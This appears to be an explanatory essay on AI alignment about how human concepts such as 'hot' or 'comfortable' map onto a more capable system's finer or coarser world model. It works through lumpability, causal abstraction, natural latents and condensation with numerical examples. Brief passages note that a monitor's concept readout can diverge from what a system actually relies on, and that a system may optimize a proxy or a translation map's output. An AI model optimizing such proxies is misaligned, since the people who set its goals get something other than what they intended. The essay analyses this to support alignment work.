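# Scale mismatch between human concepts and a more capable system's world model

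## What does it mean for a fine-grained model to contain a coarse concept?

Scale mismatch is a difference between the units people use to think about the world and the units a more capable AI system uses to represent it. People think in terms of objects, persons and institutions, while a system with more data and computing power could represent the same surroundings in terms of molecules, populations, or quantities that no language has a word for. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because people state their goals in their own units. Someone who tells a system to keep the patients on a ward comfortable assumes that something in the system corresponds to "patient" and to "comfortable".

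A person walks into a room and thinks, "the room is hot". A system monitoring the same room tracks the position and velocity of every air molecule but stores no temperature. The mean kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature, so the tracked velocities are enough to determine whether the room is hot. The system's model contains the person's concept in the sense that this answer follows from what the system stores. In another sense it lacks the concept, because none of the system's calculations involves a temperature.

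### The basic terms

The system's record of the molecules and the rules it uses to predict their behavior make up its world model. A world model is the part of a system that represents its surroundings and how they change, and that the system uses to make predictions. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a precise definition. A survey of the field, *World Models* (2026), traces the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The survey stresses that a world model only has to represent enough of the world for useful prediction and control. Systems with different tasks and capacities can therefore need different variables, which is how scale mismatch arises.

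Some of those variables are latent, meaning that the model does not observe them but uses them to explain what it observes. The person's "hot" is latent. She feels her skin prickle and sees a colleague take off a jacket, and she explains both by a temperature that she does not observe. A model's ontology is the set of variables and kinds of thing it uses to represent the world. A level of description is one of several sets of variables that can describe the same part of the world. For example, the air in the room can be described at the level of molecules or at the level of temperature, pressure and volume.

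Discussions of levels tend to conflate scale and grain, which can vary independently. Scale is the size, in space or time, of the things being described. Grain is how many distinctions the description makes. A register of every resident's age describes a large thing, a city, in fine grain. Classifying a single cell as "alive or dead" uses the coarsest possible grain for something tiny. The molecular record and the thought "the room is hot" describe the same room at different grains. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps each fine-grained state to one coarse-grained state, such as averaging the kinetic energy of the molecules and comparing the result with a threshold.

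The system in the room has finer units than the person, but a system could also have broader ones. Suppose a controller for a district's heating stores only one average temperature per building. A building with one hot and one cold room can then have the same stored value as a building with two mild rooms, so the controller can't determine whether a particular room is hot. A system's units could also cut across the human ones. A system that budgets energy might sort rooms by the heat needed to bring them to 20 degrees. This could put a large, slightly cold hall in the same class as a small, freezing closet, while separating two rooms at the same temperature. The human concept can be computed from finer units, but not from broader or cross-cutting ones unless another variable supplies the missing information. For example, a budgeting system that also stores each room's heat capacity can recover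 the temperature.

The best-known reason to expect human concepts to survive such differences is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of mind will come to use, including most human concepts. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information that is relevant far away from it. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth's example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Chaotic motion wipes out every detail of the balls' positions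 and velocities except what the motion conserves, which leaves the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. The ideal gas law relies on the same summary, and "hot" is a related concept. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gives the example of a water bottle, which contains roughly a mole of particles but needs only six numbers to describe its position. Wentworth presents the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, still to be tested. Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* also separates the claim that small summaries exist from the claim that many different cognitive systems learn to use them. The two claims need separate evidence, because a good summary can exist without a given system computing it.

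### Definable

In the weakest sense, a model contains a concept if the concept is definable in it, meaning that some function of the fine-grained states gives the concept's value. By this standard, the molecular system contains "hot", but it also contains almost any other concept. A table that labels every possible arrangement of the molecules "hot" or "not hot" is such a function, and so is a table that assigns the labels at random. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth estimates that there are about two to the power of two to the power of a million possible yes-or-no classifiers for a one-megabyte image. "Contains an apple" is one of them, and all of them are definable in the pixels. We therefore learn almost nothing about a concept or a sufficiently fine model from the fact that the concept is definable in it.

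Claims about neural networks can be empty in the same way. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider a network that receives observations of a world and turns them into internal states. They say that these states contain a model M of the world when two ways of computing M's value agree. The first computes it directly from the world. The second passes the world through the sensor and the first part of the network, then applies a map g from the internal states to M. If g may be any function, the condition is trivial, since one can pick g first and let M be whatever results. If g is very complicated, it may be performing the computation that the investigator credits to the network. Wentworth describes an extreme case in which a system encrypts everything on the way in, decrypts it on the way out, and behaves optimally, although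 what happens in between looks like noise. Anyone with the key could still define all the concepts in terms of that noise.

Li and colleagues respond by requiring both routes to use simple functions, from classes that the investigator chooses in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function. For the direct route from the world to M, there is often no mathematical description of the world to work with, so they accept functions that a person can understand, in practice the judgments of human labellers. They concede that this class is vague. They also call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the raw input. This condition excludes more than one might guess, because counts of which words occur near which others already give a rough linear picture of geography and social relations. If a language model's internal states give the same picture,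 it may come from the text alone.

A translation map is a function from a model's internal states to the values of a human concept. A concept is recoverable if a translation map of limited complexity gives its values accurately, even in situations that weren't used to find the map. Recoverability is the part of definability that remains useful. It doesn't specify how simple the map must be, and a concept that needs a slightly more complex map than the investigator allowed will count as absent.

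### Closed

A coarse concept is closed if its present value is enough to predict its future, so that finer details add nothing to the prediction. Closure therefore depends on how the world changes over time, whereas definability requires only a function from fine-grained states to the concept's values. Computer programs are the standard illustration. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world* that when a machine executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. One can predict what the program will do without knowing anything about the hardware.

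A three-state Markov chain is enough to work through the difference. The probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state, and the rows give those probabilities.

| From | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| state 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| state 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose that a coarse description merges states 1 and 2 into a block A and keeps state 3 as B. State 1 stays put with probability 0.5 and state 2 with probability 0.7, but both move to state 3 with probability 0.2. Knowing that the process is in A is therefore enough to give the exact chance of a move to B, whichever of the two states it is in. From B the process moves to A with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The coarse description is thus itself a Markov chain, with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Its long-run behaviour also agrees with that of the original, since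 the fine chain spends 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 of its time in states 1, 2 and 3, and the coarse chain spends 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B.

If states 2 and 3 are merged instead, knowing that the system is in the merged block doesn't determine its chance of moving to state 1, because that chance is 0.1 from state 2 and 0.2 from state 3. Merging 1 and 3 fails for the same reason, since they move to state 2 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. All three ways of merging two states are equally definable, but only the merger of 1 and 2 is closed.

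When a merger fails, the past carries information that the present coarse state lacks. If the process has just entered the block {2, 3} from state 1, it is in state 2 with probability 0.6 and in state 3 with probability 0.4, and its chance of returning to state 1 on the next step is 0.14. If it stays in the block for one more step, that chance rises to about 0.142, a change so small that an observer with only coarse data could easily take the block for a closed one. An observer who sees the fine states would make forecasts for states 2 and 3 that differ by a factor of two. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, prove that the coarse past can never add more to a forecast, on top of the present coarse state, than the present fine state does. A concept can therefore look closed to people who observe the world only through it, and still leave out information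 that a finer model would capture.

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the general condition, strong lumpability. A division of the fine states into blocks is strongly lumpable if, for any two blocks, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second. Those shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the coarse chain. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states their theorem that the coarse process is Markov for every starting distribution over the fine states if and only if this condition holds.

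Symmetry is one way to meet this condition. Atay and colleagues take an example from Kemeny and Snell about the weather in the Land of Oz, where a sunny day never follows a sunny day, rain and snow are equally likely after sun, and each is followed by sun with probability 1/4. Swapping the labels "rain" and "snow" leaves the transition table unchanged, so one can merge them into "bad weather" without loss. Symmetry is sufficient but not necessary. In the table above, swapping states 1 and 2 changes the numbers, but one can still merge them without loss.

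Strong lumpability is rare in systems with any internal variety, as a second example from Atay and colleagues shows. A hundred agents each hold one of two opinions. At every step, one agent meets another and either copies its opinion or, with some small probability, takes the opposite. The full description has 2^100 states. The obvious summary is the total number of agents who hold the first opinion, which has 101 possible values. This summary is closed if every agent is equally likely to meet every other. It is no longer closed if the agents form two communities of 50 with weaker ties between them than within them, because the same total can result from a consensus in one community or an even spread over both. Counting each community separately gives a closed summary with 51 × 51 = 2,601 states. That is still tiny compared with the full description, but it is a different summary from the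 one a newspaper would report.

Most uses also don't require exact closure. If state 2 in the first table moved to state 3 with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, and stayed put with probability 0.69 to keep the row sum at 1, merging states 1 and 2 would no longer give exact closure. But a coarse model that kept using 0.2 would err by at most 0.01 in its next-step forecast, and over the long run it would put the process in state 3 for 33.3 percent of the time when the true figure is 34.1 percent. Atay and colleagues measure such failures by comparing the result of running the fine dynamics and then coarsening with the result of coarsening first and then running the coarse dynamics. The size of the failure is the largest gap between the two results over some set of states of interest, so it depends heavily on which states are included. Temperature is very nearly closed for the air in an ordinary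 room. If all the fast molecules were in one corner, the mean energy would be the same but the next few moments would be different. Nobody includes that arrangement among the states of interest, because it does not come about by itself.

### Closed under intervention

A concept that is closed while nobody interferes may stop being closed when somebody does, because an intervention can create conditions that would not arise by themselves. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) treats strong lumping as a special case of weak lumping, which requires the coarse process to be Markov only for some starting distributions. For example, take the chain with rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and merge states 2 and 3. The merger breaks Kemeny and Snell's condition, since the two states return to state 1 with different probabilities,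 0.1 and 0.3. But a run that begins in state 1 is equally likely to enter the block at either state, and the two remain equally likely for as long as it stays there. An observer of the coarse process therefore sees a Markov chain that leaves the block with probability 0.2 at every step, and no amount of watching will reveal that the two states differ. If someone places the process in state 3, however, the probability of leaving at the next step is 0.3.

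Causal abstraction is the stricter relation that covers such cases. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines it for models that consist of variables, an equation for each variable that gives its value from the others and from background conditions, and a list of allowed interventions. An intervention overrides some of the equations and sets their variables to chosen values. Suppose a map sends each state of a low-level model to a state of a high-level model. We can either carry out an intervention in the low-level model and translate the result into a high-level state, or translate the intervention first and run the high-level equations. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if both methods give the same result for every allowed intervention and all background conditions. Every high-level state must also correspond to at least one low-level state.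 Strong lumpability requires every state in a block to lead to the same coarse future, and causal abstraction extends this requirement to cases where an intervention changes part of the system while the rest follows its own laws.

The two authors' election example shows which interventions the demand excludes. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition after a campaign that may run either of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond alike. The high-level model drops the individuals and keeps the number of yes votes in each group, plus the winner. Running an advertisement translates to the high-level model, and so does fixing all 33 votes in a group, since that fixes the group's total. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes does not translate, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33, so the intervention matches no setting of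 the high-level variables. The three totals are therefore an adequate description of the electorate for a campaign that can only buy advertisements, but not for one that can reach single voters, because the totals cannot express that option.

Beckers and Halpern also warn against merging variables by adding them up when equal sums can have different outcomes. For example, two arrangements of the air molecules in a room can have the same mean energy but differ in whether a thermostat by the door switches on in the next second. A system able to steer molecules could exploit that difference. People cannot, and Rosas and colleagues suggest that it rarely troubles them because warming a whole glass of water is easy, while changing the momentum of one particular molecule in it is almost impossible. Human concepts are closed for most of the interventions people can make. This depends on the limits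 of what people can do as well as on the concepts, so it gives no assurance that the concepts will be closed for a system that can do more.

An earlier, looser definition by Rubenstein and colleagues allowed one to choose the probabilities of the background conditions and to match up interventions separately from states. Beckers and Halpern show that, with convenient choices, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other, so this definition is empty in the same way as definability. In their own version, the map between states determines the map between interventions. The variant they expect to be most useful in practice sorts the low-level variables into clusters and gives each cluster its own high-level variable, as in the election. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) constructs other abstractions in which clusters of low-level variables do not line up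 with single high-level ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the framework to high-level models that are only roughly right, which is the case that matters for "hot", "patient" or "comfortable". The same two-route comparison can also be used to test what happens inside a trained network.

### Used

Whether a concept is closed depends on the concept and the part of the world it is applied to, not on what any particular system computes. A system uses a concept if it relies on it to make its own predictions and plans. The molecular system in the room may model a gas for which temperature is closed to many decimal places and still never compute a temperature. Conversely, a forecaster that sorts trading days into "calm" and "nervous" and predicts from the label is using a concept that is probably far from closed.

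Li and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner to explain what it means for a network to use a model. The world is the living room in all its detail, and the model is the robot's position on a simple floor plan. The network that drives the robot uses this model if the robot's position on the floor plan is enough to determine what the motors do. Good performance does not show that a network uses a model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

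It is also not enough that an investigator can read the concept off the internal states. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, and did so better than any earlier method. The concept could be recovered with about the simplest map possible, but that doesn't show that the network relied on the unit for its predictions. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that raised doubts about this, and they call the results unclear. The direct test is to change the internal state that seems to carry the concept and see whether the output changes as it should. Even a positive result would leave out part of what matters for a planning system, because Li and colleagues' definition deals with how a network represents the present state of the world and leaves the effects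 of actions to later work.

A concept may be recoverable from a system that doesn't use it, which limits how far someone monitoring the system can trust the reading. Suppose an operator uses a translation map to read "the room is hot" from the molecular system, but the system bases its decisions entirely on the molecules. In ordinary conditions the reading and the decisions agree, because mean energy and molecular detail change together. In an unusual arrangement of molecules, the reading may still be correct but no longer help predict what the system will do next.

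The problem is worse for someone who wants to set a goal. Wentworth observes that human values are a function of human latent variables, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and have no direct preferences about quantum states. A goal about such things can steer a system only if the system plans using a variable that represents them. If the molecular system has no variable for temperature, training it to keep the room cool will tie the goal to something it does represent, perhaps the velocities of the molecules that strike the thermometer. An external translation map could supply the missing variable, but the system would then optimize the map's output, including over arrangements of molecules that nobody checked when fitting the map.

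## When is translation between two models' concepts guaranteed?

A translation map can work only if the system's internal variables contain the information that determines the human concept. One could check this by inspecting each system. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead look for a property of the concept that guarantees this information will be there, whatever the other model's internal structure. They describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who learn probabilistic models of the same environment. Alice can represent a person and Bob a more capable system.

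Two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models it with a large neural network. Both assign the same odds to the next number. Alice wants to know whether anything in the network corresponds to the die's bias.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. Both agents divide some piece of the world into the same two observable parts, X1 and X2. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, although they may disagree about the rest of the world. Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two parts.

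### Mediation and redundancy

Two portions of the air in a room, a few metres apart, each contain a great many molecules. Their states are related, because if one portion is hot, the other probably is too. But someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about one portion by studying the molecules of the other. Temperature therefore mediates between the two portions, meaning they are independent given its value. It is also redundant, meaning either portion alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural over two variables X1 and X2 if it has both properties.

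A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. A complete record of X1 mediates, because someone who has it can't learn more about X2 by looking at X1 again, but X2 does not determine that record. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because anyone can state it without looking at either part, but it mediates only if the two parts are already independent. A natural latent contains only what the parts have in common. An exact natural latent exists only where some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the parts are independent given that common value.

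Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so each condition comes with an error, measured in bits. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, and a fair coin flip has one bit of it. If A is Alice's latent, H(A | X1) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once X1 is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(A | X1) and H(A | X2). The mediation error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the actual distribution with one in which the parts are independent given the latent. For two parts, it equals the average number of bits that X1 reveals about X2 once the latent is known.

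X1 and X2 can also be the states of one system at two times. The conditions then require more than lumpability, because the earlier value of the coarse variable must still be recoverable from the later state. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents of this kind wherever one component of the state persists while the rest gets scrambled.

### The two theorems

Suppose Bob's latent B mediates between X1 and X2, and Alice's latent A is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that B then determines A. B captures all the information that X1 and X2 share, and this includes A because either one alone determines A.

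With errors, Bob's latent leaves an uncertainty about Alice's of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but a short calculation gives the same result. Imagine that Bob knows B and then also sees X1. His initial uncertainty H(A | B) is the sum of what X1 removes and what is left afterwards. What is left is at most H(A | X1), because knowing B as well can't increase it. What X1 removes is at most what it tells Bob about A and X2 together. This has two components: what X1 tells him about X2, which is the mediation error, and what it would tell him about A if he already had X2, which is at most H(A | X2). Adding up the pieces gives

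H(A | B) ≤ mediation error + H(A | X1) + H(A | X2).

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them without error. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so roughly 6 percent of the possible coins are too close to fair to tell which side they favor, and for those the median has about one bit of uncertainty. That suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

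Someone who knows the bias then has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty left about the median. The first batch fixes its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058. A direct calculation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits. Carol's median isn't a natural latent, since someone who knows only that heads won can still learn a lot about one batch from the other. The first theorem still applies because it requires only that A be redundant and that B mediate.

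Trained networks can meet the condition on B. If a network reads X1, forms an internal state and predicts X2 from that state alone, the state mediates between X1 and X2 under the network's own predictions. In the die example, any activations that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100 must encode the die's bias, at least approximately, whatever else they encode.

The second theorem concerns when Alice can be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent is a function of his. The guarantee must hold for every mediating latent Bob might use, as long as the two agents agree about X1 and X2. The first theorem gives her this guarantee if her latent is natural. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent mediates and has this guarantee, it must be natural.

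The converse has a short proof. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2. For the guarantee to cover this choice, X1 must determine Alice's latent, A. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine A too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The assumption that A mediates is still needed, because a constant is a function of anything and would otherwise also satisfy the guarantee.

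If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different labels. The converse, however, concerns the worst case. A system with limited memory is unlikely to explain its observations by keeping a full copy of them. Wentworth and Lorell expect such systems to tend toward the smallest variable that mediates, which is the natural latent where one exists. So a concept without the guarantee may still be translatable, but Alice can't know this in advance.

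### How the division into parts matters

A concept can be natural under one division of the world into parts but not under another. Suppose two insulated rooms have unrelated temperatures. If X1 is the air in one room and X2 is the air in the other, the parts share no information, so only a constant is a natural latent over them. If each part instead contains half of the air from each room, the pair of temperatures is a natural latent.

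Whether a concept meets the redundancy condition also depends on the size of the parts. A carbon atom in a dog could equally well be part of a cat or an elephant, whatever its state, so "dog" fails the condition badly if the parts are atoms. This is an obvious objection to the approach, and the usual reply is that the parts should be larger. A piece of tissue that contains the animal's DNA is enough to identify the species, and so is a good view of its head.

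A constructed example shows how quickly uncertainty about a hidden bit falls as the parts get larger. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each of many particles carries a copy that is correct with probability 0.6. Given the bit, the particles are independent, so the bit mediates exactly, however they are grouped. A single particle removes very little of the uncertainty about the bit, but in a group of 101, the majority is wrong only about 2.1 percent of the time. Knowing only the majority value leaves about 0.15 bits of uncertainty, and also knowing the size of the majority reduces this to about 0.08. With 1,001 particles, the majority is wrong less than once in ten billion cases.

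| Particles in each part | Uncertainty about the bit given one part (bits) | Bound on the uncertainty given Bob's latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 1.94 |
| 101 | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | less than 0.000000001 | less than 0.000000001 |

The bound for single particles is useless because the hidden bit has only one bit of uncertainty. Translation really can fail in this case, since Bob can use one of the two particles as his latent and learn almost nothing about the hidden bit. When the two parts are groups of 1,001 particles, Bob can infer the bit almost with certainty from any latent that mediates between them.

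Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same remedy for a die of unknown bias. Splitting 1,000 rolls into two parts of 500 gives a much better bound than the poor one from treating each roll as a separate part.

This helps when a system has finer units than people have. If Bob's latent makes all the particles independent of one another, it also makes any two groups of them independent. Alice can then choose groups as large as she likes, even if Bob doesn't think in terms of groups. So if a system accounts for every correlation among atoms, the theorem can apply to concepts that only show up in large collections of atoms. The argument doesn't work for a system with broader units than people have. A latent that mediates between two large groups may leave out the correlations within each group, and therefore any concept that concerns only one of them. For example, the district's heating controller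 may make no predictions about single rooms that Alice could agree or disagree with.

### Concepts held only in the arrangement of parts

Larger parts help when the concept has many faint copies, but some concepts have none. Let X1 and X2 be two independent fair coin flips, and let the concept be whether they differ, which is called their XOR, for "exclusive or". The two flips together determine the XOR, but either flip alone gives no information about it, so redundancy fails by a full bit. Because the flips are independent, Bob has no correlation to explain and doesn't need a latent. If he uses none, his latents don't determine the XOR.

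The XOR of 2,000 flips, which is whether the number of heads is odd, is just as elusive. A part with 1,999 of the flips still leaves one full bit of uncertainty, whereas half as many noisy particles would be enough to determine the hidden bit. Human concepts can have this form too. Nobody can tell from a key alone whether it fits a particular lock. Similarly, the position of one arm in a complicated machine may be compatible with several different tasks, and people can tell which one the machine is doing only from the whole arrangement.

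The same system at different times can sometimes provide the missing copies. If the arrangement lasts, X1 can be the whole system at one moment and X2 the whole system at a later one, and each reveals the XOR. This works even if the individual coins change, for example because a mechanism keeps turning both over together at random moments. After a while, the XOR is the only information the earlier and later states share, which makes it a natural latent between the two times. A committee whose members change while its rules stay the same might be a concept of this kind.

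This does not help with arrangements that occur only once or break up quickly. It is also unclear how to state redundancy for ordinary objects. Requiring every atom in a dog to reveal the dog is too strict. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) also uses a weaker condition, under which a latent only has to remain recoverable when any one part is missing, but people can recognize a dog with far more than one atom missing.

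An intermediate condition might require most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms to reveal the concept, but this isn't enough. A secret-sharing code from cryptography is a counterexample. It spreads a secret over many pieces so that any sufficiently large sample reveals the secret, while smaller samples reveal nothing. The secret satisfies the sampling condition but doesn't mediate between the pieces, because they remain dependent on one another even for someone who knows it. Another option is to go up in steps, from atoms to molecules to cells, and define each level's concepts over the units of the level below, but this requires identifying the intermediate levels first.

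### Condensation and several levels at once

A natural latent is a single variable over a fixed set of parts, but a world model contains many latents, some of which concern a handful of parts and others thousands. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory of this more general case, called condensation. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions.

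The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. Differential equations, for example, belong in a notebook tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, a clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. Ordinary compression doesn't have to limit how much is fetched, so it can mix everything together. Organizing the notebooks this way means that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question, a property that *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls "local relevance."

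In the probabilistic version of the theory, the questions are the variables to explain and the notebooks are latent variables. The score of a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to the answers, each conditioned on the more widely shared latents above it. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this joint entropy for every set of questions.

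Gillen and Chiang report Eisenstat's conditions for a perfect condensation, which resemble layered versions of redundancy and mediation. Any single variable that a latent contributes to must be enough to determine that latent. The latents must also be independent given the more widely shared latents above them. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same variables, their concepts correspond when each latent is taken together with all those above it. An approximate version allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is the special case with one shared latent at the top and one private latent for each variable.

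They also work through an example with several levels, in which thirty-six points in the plane fall into four clusters and the clusters form two groups. A model that generates the points one by one, each from all the earlier ones, describes the complete set as briefly as possible but describes most smaller sets inefficiently. A model with variables for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape comes close to the shortest possible description for most sets. Its descriptions are slightly longer than the minimum because a single point reveals the centre of its cluster only roughly.

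This kind of agreement is easiest when the levels are far apart in scale. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a picture of a tree in which one latent gives the position and orientation of the whole tree and others describe its branches. To keep the two levels separate, one must be able to infer the tree's overall shape from points outside any given branch. This is easy if the branch is a twig and hard if it makes up a third of the tree.

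Some systems have no gap between levels. One is a simple model of a magnet near its critical temperature, in which large regions of aligned atoms contain smaller islands with the same shapes. Another is a random walk that two agents divide into intervals at different points. In the random walk, Eisenstat expects a few of one agent's variables to determine each of the other's with reasonable confidence, but doesn't expect the variables to match one to one. If a system's units are only somewhat larger or smaller than human ones, people might likewise have to translate each of their concepts into a few of the system's variables.

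Condensation doesn't solve the problem of XOR. Suppose the three questions ask for the results of two fair coin flips and their XOR. Each answer has one bit of entropy, and any two determine the third, so all three have two bits in total. With a private notebook for each answer, a visitor who asks all three questions must read three bits. With notebooks only for the two flips, both also tagged for the XOR, a visitor who asks only about the XOR must read two bits to get a one-bit answer. Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, because interaction information, a measure of what three variables share, can be negative, and XOR is the standard example.

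Grain also causes trouble in the version of the theory that works with particular strings of bits. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 percent of the digits are ones. A long string of this kind can be compressed to about 0.88 bits per digit, but a notebook for a single digit can't be shorter than one bit. One must therefore either ignore the bias toward ones or store the digits in groups, which makes a visitor who asks about just one digit read the whole group. As with the noisy particles, the regularity is only worth recording when one handles many digits together.

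The theory is still developing. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that low cost implies approximate versions of the two conditions, but the converse needs a stronger recoverability condition. Someone also has to choose the questions, and Demski observes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Eisenstat's results therefore let two agents agree on concepts at many levels only if they have first agreed on what there is to explain.

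### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems guarantee only that Alice's concept is definable in Bob's latent. They don't limit how complex the translation map can be, so the concept may still not be recoverable. Even when two natural latents determine each other, converting one into the other can be hard if they have many possible values. For a yes-or-no concept, the conversion only has to match two labels with two others. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

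Translation of a concept isn't guaranteed unless the concept is redundant over some division the agents share. It is an open question how many everyday concepts this excludes. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool. On this view, concepts such as cars, trees and rolling would be more complicated structures made of several latents, some of them natural only given the values of others. The guarantee for a single latent doesn't automatically extend to such a structure.

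When one agent is more capable than the other, the most important assumption is that both make the same predictions about X1 and X2. This assumption is likely to fail in that case, because better prediction is a large part of what makes a system more capable. The error terms in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences between the agents' predictions.

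Even a slight disagreement can matter. Suppose Alice is certain that two files contain the same million random bits, while Bob sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the copying failed and the second file is unrelated to the first. For Alice, the shared bit string is an exact natural latent. Bob may use the second file as his latent, which leaves him uncertain about roughly 1,000 bits of the first file on average. That average overstates the problem, because he expects the translation to be perfect in 999 cases out of 1,000.

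The first theorem goes further when applied entirely within Bob's predictions. Suppose Alice's concept is whatever she reads off X1 by some fixed rule. Then any latent of Bob's that mediates between X1 and X2 must determine her reading, up to the uncertainty that Bob would still have about it after seeing X2. The guarantee depends on how well X2 reveals her reading under the predictions of Bob, the better predictor, and not on Alice's own predictions.

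For a yes-or-no concept, a few exceptions weaken the guarantee only slightly. Suppose nurses can judge whether a patient is comfortable from either the patient's face or the heart rate. If Bob expects the two judgments to differ in 1 percent of cases, any latent in his model that mediates between face and heart rate leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the face-based judgment. If he expects them to differ in 10 percent of cases, the limit is 0.47 bits. He might, for example, know of a drug that relaxes the face without relieving pain, and his model might have separate variables for a relaxed face and for the absence of pain where the nurses have one. These percentages depend on how often patients receive the drug, which a system that can administer it could change.

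## If useful abstractions exist at many scales, what picks out the human one?

The theorems on natural latents guarantee that a concept can be translated once someone has chosen it and the parts of the world it is defined over. They don't determine which concepts a given mind will choose. The air in a meeting room has a temperature, but it also has eddies, a draught by the window and a carbon dioxide level that climbs through the afternoon. Each of these summarizes many molecules, and a mind with limited memory can't track every such summary. Even if natural abstractions exist at all these scales, we would need a further argument to show that a more capable system would settle on the ones people use.

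### The price of a distinction

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, treat the choice of grain as a trade between cost and benefit. Let X be the detailed state of something, Y the thing one wants to predict, and Z a summary of X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and it measures what the summary costs. I(Z;Y) is the number of bits that Z reveals about Y, and it measures what the summary is good for. The best summary is the one that minimizes

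I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where β is the number of bits of description one is willing to pay for a bit of prediction. At β = 0 the best summary lumps all states together, and as β grows it becomes as detailed as one likes. Tishby and colleagues note that the trade-off has no single right solution.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be in any of four states: strong pain from a wound, strong nausea, slight soreness or slight queasiness. The probability that the patient calls a nurse within the hour is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. For someone who doesn't know the state, there is a 50% chance of a call, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the state lowers this to 0.595 bits on average, so the state takes two bits to record and carries about 0.405 bits of information about the call.

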